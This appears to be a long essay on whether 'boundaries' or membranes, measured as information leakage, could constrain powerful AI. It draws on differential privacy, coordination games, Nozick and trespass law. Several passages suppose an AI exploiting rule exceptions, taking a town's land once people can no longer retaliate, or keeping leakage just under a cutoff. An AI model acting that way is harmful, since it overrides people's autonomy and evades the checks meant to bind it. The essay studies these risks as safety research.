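A commenter on Cederborg's post objected that people should prevent such an AI from existing instead of trying to limit the harm afterwards. The commenter wanted a democratic world government to use powerful AI tools to hold back superintelligence while alignment research continued, and found corrigibility more convincing than membranes as a way to operate a powerful AI safely. Cederborg agreed about prevention and replied that the main reason to look for necessary features is to persuade designers to abandon a dangerous project before completing it.

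Cederborg also thought that definitions of corrigibility could have hidden flaws. For example, a corrigible AI might have to explain each proposal until its operator understands it. If explaining a moral theory that thoroughly amounts to converting the operator, the AI has in effect chosen the operator's values. The commenter conceded that preventing manipulation is one of the more fragile parts of corrigibility.

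Cederborg leaves open the possibility that membranes help against an AI that isn't trying to hurt anyone. The AI at the chemical plant is only trying to save money. Once engineers have closed the gaps they know about, it has no particular reason to look for new ways to poison the neighbours, though it might still find one by accident.

### A cumulative budget

One way to address accumulation is to limit the total leakage as well as the leakage at each step. If the total limit is 1 bit over 10,000 steps, both the single 10-bit intrusion and the steady leak of 0.009 bit per step exceed it.

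Statisticians use budgets like this in differential privacy, a way of publishing facts about a group without revealing much about any member. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. An answer has a privacy loss of at most *a* if including one person's record, or leaving it out, can't make any result more than e^a times as likely:

P(result | record included) ≤ e^a × P(result | record left out)

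The same inequality must hold with the two sides swapped. When *a* is 0.1, for example, a result can become at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

Privacy losses add up. If each of two answers can become at most e^0.1 times as likely, the pair can become at most e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2 times as likely. This composition rule holds even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A hospital with a total budget of 1 can therefore answer ten questions at 0.1 each before it has to stop.

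A similar rule for boundaries would limit the factor by which an AI's actions outside the permitted channels could change the probability of anything that might happen to a person. This would be stricter than a budget in bits because it restricts the worst case instead of the average. All three of Smith's programs would violate it, since each has outputs that are certain for some secrets and impossible for others. The rule would also limit harm directly, because the AI could not raise anyone's probability of death by more than the permitted factor. But the budget would have to be very small. Roughly 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so a yearly budget of 0.1 per person would still allow about six million more deaths.

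All AIs would also have to share a single budget for each person being protected. If each AI had its own budget, a billion AIs could together do almost anything, and an AI could get more budget by copying itself. Sharing one budget per person avoids this, but it requires a common record of what every AI has used, and rival companies and governments would have to report that use honestly.

It is less clear what should happen when a budget runs out. A hospital can stop answering questions, but an AI whose machines share the air with people can't easily stop affecting them. If its ordinary operation leaks 0.0001 bit a second, a budget of 1 bit lasts less than three hours and might run out while the AI is driving someone home. Renewing the budget every day would keep the AI running, but even 0.01 bit a day comes to 292 bits over eighty years. Daily renewal therefore makes sense only if the effects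 wear off, as alcohol's do, rather than building up in the body as lead does.

Adding up leaks can also make a safe series of acts look as bad as a dangerous one. Smith compares guessing a secret number one value at a time, as at a password prompt, with asking whether the number is at least as large as some value. His measure assigns 1 bit to each question of either kind. If there are about a million possible numbers, twenty well-chosen comparisons identify the secret, while twenty single guesses have about a 2 in 100,000 chance of finding it. A budget that adds up the bits therefore allows the same number of questions of each kind.

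In differential privacy, the publisher's software adds the noise, so a mathematician can prove how much each answer reveals. Boundaries lack this advantage because nobody designed the natural variation in a person's blood. Engineers would have to estimate how much an AI's actions change the probabilities, including those of events too rare to appear in their data.

A leakage budget would not count the forged letter or the minds that Steve never hears about. Engineers could extend the budget to what people see and hear, but one spoken sentence can carry dozens of bits, so a budget small enough to prevent a one-bit poisoning would be too small for even a short greeting.

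## Can boundaries serve as a shared norm if observers choose different settings?

A leakage budget works only if someone can impose it on every AI. Imposing one may be unnecessary if Critch is right that norms of respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems share a world. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he calls respect for boundaries a "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by picking the option that stands out.

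Critch thinks boundaries stand out as a possible shared norm because beings with quite different values can all use the concepts that define them, Claude Shannon's mutual information and Judea Pearl's account of cause and effect. He also points to the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires scientists to respect people's ability to make their own decisions. He regards science as a kind of superhuman intelligence, so he sees the report as a precedent. The precedent is weak, since humans wrote the report for other humans, who already shared most of their values.

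Critch labels the conjecture speculation, though he adds "I think there's a theorem here". Nobody appears to have proved one.

Jonas Hallgren tried to supply the game theory in *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* (2023). In one example, a used computer is for sale. The seller would like $500 to $800, the buyer would pay $400 to $600, and they would normally settle on about $550. If the buyer can tell that the seller is happy with the deal, the buyer pushes for a lower price, so people have a reason to keep their thoughts behind a boundary. Another example is "angle shooting" in poker, such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. Hallgren advises honest players to leave a table that tolerates this and find one that doesn't. Tables where players respect boundaries would then attract more players and become more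 common.

Hallgren compares this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best over time by cooperating, though each could gain in any single round by cheating. The comparison is informal, with no payoffs or proof. Repeated games also don't single out this norm. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues note in *Why norms are categorical* (2018) that standard models can sustain almost any norm, as long as players punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. For example, poker players could settle just as firmly on treating angle shooting as part of the game.

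### Critch's later version

Critch returned to the subject in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). Two people who have to meet in Paris but can't call each other will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines members of every plausible civilisation doing the same with a moral question, each trying to give the answer that most of the others would give. He argues that if they were asked whether stealing is good or bad, they would answer "bad". His reasons are that a short argument shows stealing wrecks the plans that any complex society depends on, that arguments for stealing are contrived, and that everyone could expect everyone else to notice the difference.

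Critch defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. In a comment, he says he chose the word after looking for an English term for taking things out of someone else's boundary.

The new version is more careful than the old one, but it is also narrower, and Critch calls its central principle only "theorem-like". He asks whether violating boundaries counts for or against an act, all else being equal, and says he is not claiming that everyone will easily agree on the exceptions. A cutoff is harder to converge on than a yes-or-no answer. Critch mentions that the error in estimating a crowd's typical answer can shrink with only the cube root of the number of respondents when answers lie on a continuous scale, compared with the square root for yes-or-no questions. Cutting the error to a tenth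 would then take a thousand times as many respondents instead of a hundred times as many.

Critch also endorses upholding resource boundaries that are "mutually legible", meaning that the parties can already see where they lie. An exchange in the comments below the essay shows that this is a strong assumption. A commenter pointed out that programmers constantly stop AI coding agents that have gone wrong and take back their computing resources, and that a civilisation made up of such agents might never think of this as theft. Critch asked how often the programmer steps in per token (a word or part of a word that the agent produces). If the programmer stepped in after more than half of all tokens, he would find it strange to call the coding agent an agent in its own right, and would consider drawing the boundary around the larger system. Whether the programmer is stealing therefore depends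 on where the boundary lies, and Critch suggested using a threshold to place it.

### Why a shared measure is not enough

Two observers can both measure leakage in bits and still draw different boundaries. In the earlier example of four candidate boundaries, an observer with a size penalty of 0.05 draws a person's boundary at the skin, while one with a penalty of 0.01 includes the person's clothes and phone. If someone takes the phone from a café table, only the second observer sees a violation under the entry rule. If the second observer then grabs the thief's arm, the first sees an unprovoked violation and may decide to punish the second.

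When observers disagree about where a boundary is, there may be no fact that makes one of them mistaken. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real edges in the world, and argues that the mathematics alone supports only the former. Where a blanket falls depends partly on the modeller's choices, including which part to call the inside, so half a cell can have a blanket just as a whole cell can.

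Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make certain neurons in the spinal cord fire, which makes the leg kick. Suppose a modeller treats the brain's command as the inside. Its Markov blanket, which serves as the patient's boundary, then has to include both the spinal neurons and the doctor's hammer. The hammer is included because someone who knows that the neurons fired will suspect a command from the brain unless they also know that the hammer struck.

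Critch's formula avoids this oddity because it conditions only on the present, but its result still depends on the model. In a model where the hammer acts directly on the spinal neurons, the tap counts as infiltration. In a more detailed model, the tap stretches a muscle, and sensors in the muscle send signals to the neurons. If those sensors belong to the passive boundary, the tap causes no infiltration.

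Observers who agree on a cutoff can still measure different amounts of leakage if they use different models. Critch would object that his variables are not a model, since he stipulates that they describe literally everything in the world. But no observer has such a description, so anyone who tries to measure leakage will use a model.

### An enforcement game

Suppose that two observers have somehow agreed on every setting, including a cutoff of 0.10 bit. Each measures leakage privately, with an error of up to 0.01 bit in either direction. After each act they decide at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to punish. Punishing together works well, but someone who punishes alone faces retaliation and may look like the aggressor. Hoffman and colleagues work through an example with these payoffs:

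| Your choice | Your payoff if the other punishes | Your payoff if the other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Punish | 4 | 0 |
| Hold back | 2 | 4 |

If the other observer punishes with probability q, punishing is worth 4q to you on average, and holding back is worth 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q. Punishing is better only if q is above 2/3.

Now suppose that your reading is exactly 0.10. The other observer's reading is as likely to be lower than yours as higher, so q is one half. Punishing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 3, so you hold back. The same is true of slightly higher readings. If every level of leakage is equally likely beforehand, and errors of every size up to 0.01 are equally likely too, then for a reading that exceeds the cutoff by d bits (up to 0.02),

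q = 1 − (0.02 − d)² / (8 × 0.01²)

This reaches 2/3 when d is about 0.0037, so you will punish only above 0.1037. The other observer can work this out and will do the same. But if they punish only above 0.1037, you can no longer safely punish below about 0.1073. After ten rounds of this reasoning the effective cutoff is about 0.137 bit, and after a hundred it is about 0.47, although neither observer has changed their mind about what counts as a violation. Better instruments only slow the cutoff's rise, because errors a tenth as large make each step a tenth as large.

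If observers lost so little by punishing alone that a probability below one half was enough for them to punish, the cutoff would fall instead. The observers would start punishing readings just below 0.10 and end up punishing harmless acts.

Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, prove that no cutoff is an equilibrium in a game like this, however small the errors, unless the required probability is exactly one half. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof assumes that two players each have two options, payoffs reward matching the other player, errors are private and independent, and the violation's size doesn't affect the payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful cutoffs spread and a few players tried new ones at random. The average cutoff drifted until everyone always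 punished or nobody ever did. They report similar results for large groups and for punishments that vary in severity.

The least realistic assumption is that the size of a violation doesn't affect the payoffs, because people care more about stopping serious violations. If they care enough, one cutoff can survive, but the payoffs determine where it is. Suppose punishing brings an extra benefit of 1 for every 0.2 bit of leakage. At a reading of 0.2 bit and even odds, punishing is worth 3, the same as holding back. Observers would then punish above 0.2 bit, even if they had all announced a cutoff of 0.10 bit.

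Cutoffs also work when people can act alone. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, a witness can decide whether to take on a transgressor as a partner without knowing what anyone else will decide. Hallgren's honest poker player can similarly leave once the cheating exceeds a personal limit, and players with different limits can sort themselves among different tables. But this only helps people who can leave, and people can't leave the planet when an AI's leakage exceeds their limit.

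### What stops the slide

A public measurement removes each observer's doubt about what the other saw, which is what starts the slide. If both watch the same gauge and each knows that the other is watching, then when it reads 0.101, each knows that the other has seen 0.101 and will punish, provided that both follow the norm. The gauge can be wrong about the true leakage without weakening enforcement. Partial agreement between private measurements also helps. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) finds that, in a related class of coordination games, making players' private information more similar expands the set of cutoffs that can be equilibria.

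That set can include bad cutoffs as well as good ones, so someone still has to choose a cutoff, along with the model the gauge relies on. Measuring infiltration also requires recording what happens inside a person, which most people would not want a public instrument to do.

A natural gap in the readings would be a better solution if one existed. Suppose that every act leaks either less than 0.02 bit or more than 0.5 bit. With errors of up to 0.01, no reading falls between 0.03 and 0.49, so an observer whose reading is above a cutoff in that gap knows that the other's is too. The observers don't need the same cutoff, because 0.05 and 0.4 give the same verdict on every act. Yoeli and colleagues prove more generally that, as an observer's reading crosses the cutoff, the probability that the other's reading is above it must either jump past the required level or cross that level exactly there.

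A gap like this lasts only while nobody has a reason to act in ways that produce readings inside it. An AI that benefited from leaking about 0.1 bit would soon produce such readings, and the doubts would return.

Norms based on categories have a built-in gap. Suppose an AI enters homes uninvited in one case out of five, and two observers each independently misjudge whether it entered 5 per cent of the time. When one observer thinks the AI entered, there is a 79 per cent chance that the other agrees. When one thinks it stayed out, there is only a 6 per cent chance that the other disagrees. Since 79 per cent is above the 2/3 threshold for punishing, both will punish when they see an entry.

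A leakage cutoff creates categories only if the instrument itself is coarse. Rounding a finer reading to "above" or "below" is not enough, because an observer who privately read 0.101 still knows it was close and will still hesitate. If a gauge shows only whole steps and is never off by more than one, a cutoff can hold when the required probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, which just includes the game above. If the gauge can be off by two steps, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes that game, so the cutoff fails.

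Hoffman and colleagues use this result to explain why human rights depend on belonging to the human species rather than on intelligence or the capacity to feel pain, which vary by degree. If they are right, Critch's measure is poorly suited to a norm that agents enforce by private observation, because bits, though perhaps universal, form a continuous scale. Observers can give a yes-or-no answer to the cruder question of whether an AI has broken someone's skin. But a norm that is easy to enforce can still be unjust. Hoffman and colleagues give the same explanation for the racial categories of the Jim Crow South, which the "one drop" rule kept sharply defined.

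### Making a finer line simple

*Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, November 2025) considers how groups could enforce more precise rules. "Boundary" there means the dividing line of a rule, such as the stage at which an embryo counts as a person, and not a membrane. People who punish a violation want to know that others will also see it as one, and that those others know everyone else will too. Without this common knowledge, the punishment may look improper. Benson-Tilsen thinks that even a slight complication makes common knowledge much harder to reach, but would like to see a mathematical model and allows that the claim may be false. The enforcement game is only a partial model, because its problems come from people misreading the line and not from the line's complexity.

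A norm for AI could leave the settings to a central body, or adopt boundaries that the law already draws. A country can have complicated rules because its citizens leave the details to a government. In the enforcement game, a court's verdict would act as a public measurement, since observers would only need to know what the court had decided. One drawback of delegation, Benson-Tilsen points out, is that people with new values must build a coalition to change the rules, often with partners who disagree with them about other things.

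Another solution is to make the finer line simple. Benson-Tilsen argues that a line is simple when everyone knows what it means and knows that everyone else does too, so spreading knowledge can simplify it. For example, a 28-day limit on discarding embryos looks like a compromise, and people who oppose discarding any embryo may fear that accepting it would weaken their side. If everyone knew when an embryo's first neurons form, and knew that everyone else knew, that stage could be a more stable place to stop. Benson-Tilsen compares such places to terraces on a hillside. Until people share the knowledge that creates one, it can be reasonable to keep a blunt rule.

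By this standard, mutual information is not yet a simple concept. A mathematician can define it in one line, but most people who would have to enforce the norm have never heard of it. The norm might work better among AI systems because they can all calculate mutual information, though they would still need to use the same model and cutoff.

More detailed boundaries are also easier to abuse. Benson-Tilsen warns that each exception gives other people a reason to lobby for their own, and that someone acting in bad faith can exploit it. For example, a rule against breaking the skin needs an exception for surgery, and an AI seeking access to someone's body would then have a reason to call whatever it did treatment.

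### Agents too weak to enforce the norm

Even if powerful agents enforced a norm perfectly among themselves, it might not protect anyone else. An agent benefits from respecting others' boundaries when they can retaliate, leave or offer something in return. Suppose an AI could gain 100 units by seizing a town's land, but would lose the townspeople's cooperation from the following year onwards. If their cooperation is worth 10 units a year, and the AI values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, the loss comes to 190 units and the AI leaves the land alone. If machines later take over most of the townspeople's work, reducing the value of their cooperation to 2 units a year, the loss falls to 38 units and the AI takes the land.

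Critch's definition of stealing covers only agents and subsystems "capable of mutual coordination", and it excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can anticipate them. If an AI took what it wanted from people so regularly that they came to expect it, one could argue that this was predation rather than theft.

Critch would presumably reject that reading. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he argues that the largest civilisations probably have norms that work between groups as well as within them. He expects a wide range of civilisations to recognise that it is bad to destroy another civilisation, or to exclude humans permanently as potential partners. But he thinks a civilisation can recognise a norm without following it. A commenter gave the example of a civilisation that forbids stealing from its own members and approves of stealing from outsiders.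 Critch thinks such a civilisation could recognise "stealing is bad" as the common answer and still choose not to act on it.

Shared norms sometimes protect people who can't defend themselves. Someone in a coma can't punish anyone, yet human rights protect them because they are human, while a clever chimpanzee has far fewer rights. The people who enforce these rights are human too, and have settled on a category that includes the weakest humans. If powerful AIs became the enforcers, the easiest category for them to settle on might be AIs.

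A norm among independent decision-makers is also hard to apply to people who are only partly independent. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* observed that children acquire boundaries gradually and that dying people may lose them over years, and asked whether a child's boundaries are complete at 10, 15 or 20. Neither process has a clear point at which a person gains or loses boundaries, and both involve people who depend on others for protection.

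An AI might instead respect boundaries because its designers had made it care about people's autonomy. It would then have a reason to protect people who could neither reward nor punish it, even if other agents did not. But its designers would have to choose the boundary settings themselves, because they could not wait for a norm to emerge and determine them.

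## How have ethics and law handled boundaries that need a cutoff?

Designers who had to choose a cutoff for an AI would face a problem familiar to philosophers and judges, who have had to decide when a slight intrusion on someone's body or land becomes a wrong.

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose work on the night-watchman state inspired the name of davidad's AI, discusses the problem at length in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He describes a person's rights as a line around an area in "moral space", which others may cross with that person's consent. He then asks why crossing without consent should be forbidden if the person who crosses pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the other person no worse off than before.

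One of his reasons concerns the price. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 to run a cable under your garden, and you would accept $200 or more. If the company has to ask first, you will probably agree on a price in between. If it may dig first and compensate you later, it owes you only $200 and keeps the whole benefit of the deal.

Nozick thinks fear is another reason a society may prohibit some boundary crossings outright, rather than allow them with compensation. If someone tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid, even if you think $2,000 would cover the injury. Everyone else who hears such threats will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate the people whose arms are never broken. A stranger who might borrow your car on the same terms would cause much less fear.

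But he doesn't want to prohibit every crossing without consent. People would then risk punishment for accidents, and asking first is sometimes impossible, for example when nobody can know in advance who the victim will be. He would allow some of these crossings if the person responsible pays afterwards. He admits that he has no precise principle for choosing which ones, and that allowing those with "great enough" benefits helps little unless a society has some way to decide what is great enough.

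### How small a risk is a violation?

Many acts carry a small chance of crossing the border set by someone's rights, and Nozick asks how high that chance must be before the act itself counts as a violation. He considers a cutoff on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose death counts as a harm of $10 million and the cutoff is $100. The rule then allows any act with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. It also allows a thief to take $99, although Nozick's natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. A cutoff of one penny would forbid stealing a penny, but it would also forbid any act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone.

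Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled place for the line. He also suspected that the question was badly posed, because any line between 0 and 1 on a continuous scale of probability will look arbitrary. A better theory might start from something else, such as whether anyone could have asked the person at risk. It could then forbid one act and permit another that was more likely to do harm. He added that nobody had produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

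His comparison of railways with Russian roulette shows why the probability of harm alone cannot settle which risks to allow. A railway may expose a passer-by to the same risk as a forced game of roulette, if the revolver has enough chambers. Societies allow the railway and forbid the game because trains are useful.

Leakage can't distinguish the railway from the game either, and it measures the danger less well than probability does. With one bullet in six chambers, the infiltration is about 0.65 bit if only the bullet's position leaks. It is the same with five bullets, because an observer is just as uncertain about the outcome. With one bullet in 1,250 chambers, the infiltration would fall below a cutoff of 0.01 bit, as it did for the random poisonings.

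Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that people would agree to impose "normal" risks of death on one another. Each driver, for example, endangers other people and accepts the danger from other drivers in return. This explains why a society might tolerate some risk without claiming that any particular level is special. Nozick points out that the bargain is unfair to children who die before they can impose any risks themselves. It also fits AI badly. Fumes that an AI releases into a city can't harm the AI, so it accepts no risk by letting others release them too. Its owners and customers could be harmed, but they may live elsewhere.

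### Particles in a neighbour's lungs

Pollution makes this an everyday problem. The blog post *Trivial Rights Infringements* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016) describes a driver who backs out of a driveway, sending a few particles of exhaust into a neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour owns her body and may refuse any intrusion on it, she can forbid the driver to use the car, even if the driver offers to pay her.

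David Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, develops the objection with an imaginary pollutant that people release by driving cars, mowing lawns and manufacturing toasters. It only makes people itch once a year, in proportion to how much has landed on their skin. Defenders of self-ownership want a right that holds however small the harm, because this lets them reject the forcible removal of a spare kidney without asking how much the donor would miss it. But if the size of the harm is irrelevant, justifying an itch takes as much social benefit as justifying the removal of a kidney, and making toasters could never provide that much. Sobel concludes that such a right would shut down much of the world's economy.

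An entry rule with a cutoff of zero would likewise forbid an AI to run a power station or a toaster factory.

Peter Railton (1985) argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that theories of natural property rights, which descend from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, are too strict about pollution and may be too lenient about risks that happen to cause no damage. For example, if someone fires a gun at a sleeping man and misses, no bullet enters his body or touches his belongings. Critch's measure handles this case better because it averages over what might have happened, so it can register the shot even when it misses. Railton doubted that any amendment would give these theories the right balance, and in a passage Sobel quotes, he objected to picturing people as "set apart by propertylike boundaries" at all.

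Sobel reads Nozick's answer as "cross and compensate": polluters may cross people's boundaries without asking, as long as they pay. In legal terms, this protects the boundary with a liability rule instead of a property rule. Small crossings become cheap and large ones expensive, and still no one may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Sobel thinks this also gives up the original idea, because a boundary then marks how well off others must leave you rather than what they may not do to you. He finds Nozick's attempts to limit the principle unconvincing. For instance, if the problem in the cable example is an unfair price, the company could pay more than $200.

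Sobel advises defenders of self-ownership to let the size of an infringement matter, a proposal he develops further in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. A small social benefit could then justify causing an itch, while only an enormous one could justify taking a kidney. According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, the political theorist Nicola Mulkeen objects that this ranks rights below social utility, when they were meant to rank above it. The same column mentions the economist David Friedman's example of a trespass by a single photon, which would count as an infringement under a rule without a threshold.

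Libertarians of this kind can't consistently appeal to custom to excuse a neighbour's exhaust and then reject custom on taxes. Nobody ordinarily thinks of exhaust as an assault, but Sobel points out that most people also see nothing wrong with some redistributive taxation, which these libertarians regard as a violation of property.

### Elbow room

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack argues instead that rights exist for people to exercise, so any sensible account of them must leave everyone some "elbow room". If starting a car or lighting a barbecue violated the neighbours' rights, hardly anyone could use their own property. In his view, such minor intrusions don't cross a moral boundary, so nobody has to weigh them against social benefits.

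This argument gives a reason for a threshold from within the theory. A right that nobody can use is pointless whatever one thinks about welfare, so a cutoff of zero must be wrong. The argument is much less helpful in choosing another cutoff. Suppose one neighbour barbecues every evening and another has asthma. Allowing the smoke gives the cook elbow room but takes it from the asthmatic, who can no longer sit in the garden. Counting the activities that each gains or loses gives a tie. To break it, someone has to judge how much an evening in the garden matters, how bad the asthma is, or how easily the cook could use an electric grill. Mack could call these judgements about liberty, but they look very much like judgements about how well people's lives are going.

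So the elbow-room argument supplies the threshold, but where the threshold falls seems to depend on welfare. This is awkward for Mack, who had objected that a boundary in Nozick's scheme merely specifies a level of well-being.

The argument also assumes that the person who intrudes has rights of their own to exercise. When an AI drives a passenger home, the leeway to intrude belongs to the passenger. An AI that ran a factory for nobody's benefit would have no claim to that leeway, unless people came to think that AI systems had rights too.

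### How far up a farm goes

Courts must decide cases even when no principle fixes exactly where a boundary lies. The Causby family raised chickens near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942, American military aircraft began using the airport, passing 83 feet above the farm and 18 feet above its tallest tree as they came in to land. The noise and glare kept the family awake. About 150 chickens died, many by flying into walls in fright, and the Causbys gave up the business. They sued the government for taking their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

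An old doctrine held that whoever owned land also owned the space above it without limit. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), Justice William Douglas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that this doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. But the Court rejected the government's argument that landowners have no claim to airspace they haven't built in. It said owners control at least as much airspace as they can occupy or use with the land. Flights over private land take property only if they are "so low and so frequent" that they directly and immediately interfere with the use of the land.

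Congress had already opened to the public all airspace above the minimum safe altitudes set by a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Authority. For airlines the minimum was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. For other aircraft it ranged from 300 to 1,000 feet, depending on the aircraft and the terrain. The government pointed out that the same agency had approved the path the bombers took to the runway. The Court answered that a landing path is not a minimum altitude for flight, and that if the agency ever did set the minimum at 83 feet, judges would have to consider whether that regulation was valid. The agency therefore could not count on reducing what landowners owned by lowering the minimum.

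The Court declined to say where private airspace ended. It could decide the case without a cutoff because the flights, which had ruined a chicken farm, were at 83 feet, clearly inside any reasonable boundary. By contrast, davidad's checking program would need a cutoff, because it has to approve or reject a plan, such as one to fly at 200 feet, before anyone carries it out and its effects can be observed. Rejecting every doubtful plan would also set a cutoff.

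A lower court had awarded the Causbys $2,000, but the Supreme Court left the sum unsettled and sent the case back because the lower court had not described what the government had taken. To define the boundary crossing, the description had to specify how often and how low the planes could fly, what type they were, and whether the arrangement was permanent.

Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the family had suffered at most from noise and glare, which were matters for ordinary tort law. He objected to the Court setting the boundary as much as to its location, because he worried that a constitutional boundary would be hard to move as aviation grew. He wanted to leave such adjustments to Congress.

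### Invisible fluoride

In *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), the Supreme Court of Oregon had to decide whether matter too small to see can count as a trespass when it enters someone's land. Reynolds's aluminium plant near Troutdale released about 800 pounds of fluoride compounds a day, and some of it settled on the Martins' land and poisoned their cattle. The court upheld an award of $91,500 for the loss of grazing and the deterioration of the land.

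The company had argued that the fluoride was a nuisance, not a trespass. In American law, a trespass invades an owner's exclusive possession of land, while a nuisance interferes with its use and enjoyment. The classification affected how much the Martins could recover, because Oregon allowed six years to sue for trespass but only two for nuisance, and the damage had gone on for more than four.

Trespass is close to an entry rule, since an owner can sue someone who walks across a field without harming anything. Reynolds wanted the court to exclude objects below a certain size from trespass. The court replied that earlier judges had found trespass in cases involving shotgun pellets, soot and vibrations from blasting. It preferred to consider an object's "energy or force rather than its size". Under its new definition, even energy that only a physicist could measure may count as trespass if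 it invades the owner's protected interest in exclusive possession.

That definition could have made almost everything a trespass, so the court also needed a lower limit. It said that throwing a single grain of sand onto someone's land would ordinarily not count, nor would shining a candle on the screen of a drive-in cinema. It set no numerical threshold. Whether an intrusion is too trifling to count depends partly on what the intruder did and partly on the harm to the owner's interest, so a judge can't decide by measuring the intrusion alone. For example, harmless diffuse light might become a trespass if a lens focused it and started a fire.

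The court looked for the limit in the reasons for protecting possession, but conceded that they reveal it "only vaguely". One reason was that trespassers used to provoke fights. Another was that owners feel others should leave their property alone. Neither reason has much to do with how much matter crosses the boundary. The court also acknowledged a "weighing process", in which a useful activity may sometimes prevail over an owner's claim. In an earlier Oregon case, floodlights had shone onto a neighbouring drive-in's screen. The court explained that the drive-in lost because the law did not protect that use of land against that kind of interference, even if the light was a real intrusion.

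An AI governed by a similar rule would have to know what people use their property for. Critch's infiltration is closer to the physicist's measurement than to the court's limit, because it measures whether something has entered but does not account for why anyone should mind.

Oregon has kept this approach. Its courts confirmed in *Davis v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation*, and again in *Ream v. Keen* (1992), that a trespass no longer requires a tangible, visible object. Alabama and Washington also accepted invisible trespass, but their supreme courts required substantial damage to the property. Alabama's case, in 1979, was about lead particles, and Washington's, in 1985, was about arsenic and cadmium from a copper smelter. The Washington judges did not want every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory to be able to sue. They also distinguished particles that build up on the land from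 those that soon drift away.

In Washington, a person can trespass by walking across a field even if they do no damage. The cutoff is almost zero for visible intruders, but for invisible ones it depends on harm. A single cutoff in bits would not reproduce this difference.

### Social lines with a margin

Courts never rule on most boundaries between people. Duncan Sabien's *Benign Boundary Violations*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes the line a person would draw for themselves from the line their society draws for everyone. Sabien guesses that groups set the social line at about the 90th percentile of sensitivity, so that nine people in ten will not have their personal boundaries violated if others respect the social line. He says the number is only an impression and expects it to vary between groups and subjects.

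For most people, the social line has a safety margin. A colleague who puts a hand on your arm has crossed it, but you may not mind. If you do mind, the line gives you what Sabien calls a "retroactively defensible position", because you can object and expect others to take your side. He compares this with speed limits. Police usually ignore a car doing 51 miles per hour in a 45 zone, but when something goes wrong, they can cite the limit as a clear standard. Such a line can work even if it is only roughly placed, because people mainly use it to decide whose complaint to support.

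A leakage cutoff used as a hard constraint works differently, because the AI applies it whether or not anybody objects. If designers set the cutoff for the most sensitive tenth of people, the AI might refuse to do things that the others would welcome. Sabien, for example, likes it when friends push him into a swimming pool, and he thinks asking first removes some of the gesture's value. Losing such things seems a small sacrifice for protection against a powerful AI, and Sabien accepts that small inconveniences are sometimes worth bearing to protect other people.

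The margin also leaves some people unprotected, which is a more serious problem. In an office of fifty, a cutoff at the 90th percentile leaves out about five people, who are told that they are overreacting. An AI that used the same percentile for the whole world would leave out about 800 million. The five office workers can at least tell their colleagues what bothers them, and a considerate colleague can make an exception.

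Sabien also argues that penalties need to match the offence. In a group house he ran, the only punishments were a $5 fine and expulsion, which left nothing suitable for offences in between. He would respond to slight violations with a warning or a small fine, and keep severe punishment for acts that almost everyone agrees are wrong and for people who ignore an explicit "no". Graded penalties make the exact position of the line matter less, because someone just over it receives only slightly worse treatment than someone just under it. By contrast, a plan that exceeds an AI's cutoff by a thousandth of a bit fails as completely as one that exceeds it by ten bits.

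### What makes a cutoff tolerable

The minimum altitude of 500 feet for aircraft is about as arbitrary as a cutoff of 0.05 bit, since nothing special happens when an aircraft descends from 501 feet to 499. But people can look up the minimum altitude, and a pilot can read the aircraft's height from a cockpit instrument. An AI developer could publish a leakage cutoff just as easily, but the people it protected would still not know whether an AI had exceeded it, because they can't observe their own infiltration.

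People can also challenge a legal line they think is in the wrong place. The Causbys could point to dead chickens and the Martins to poisoned cattle, and neither family had to show that a measurement had exceeded a particular threshold. Someone harmed by an AI that stayed under its cutoff could offer the same kind of evidence, but it would be irrelevant under a purely information-theoretic definition, which counts only leakage.

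Successful challenges can lead courts to revise a boundary. Aviation led them to abandon the rule that land ownership extends up to the heavens, and the Oregon court cited atomic physics when it stopped using visibility as a test for intruding objects. People could revise ε in Critch's mathematics too, but the mathematics doesn't specify who may revise it, the point on which Black disagreed with his colleagues, or whether an AI already in operation would accept the new value. Courts also revise boundaries after someone has been harmed under the old ones. That delay is tolerable for a loss like that of a chicken farm, but davidad wants to prevent catastrophes that might leave nobody alive to make the revision.

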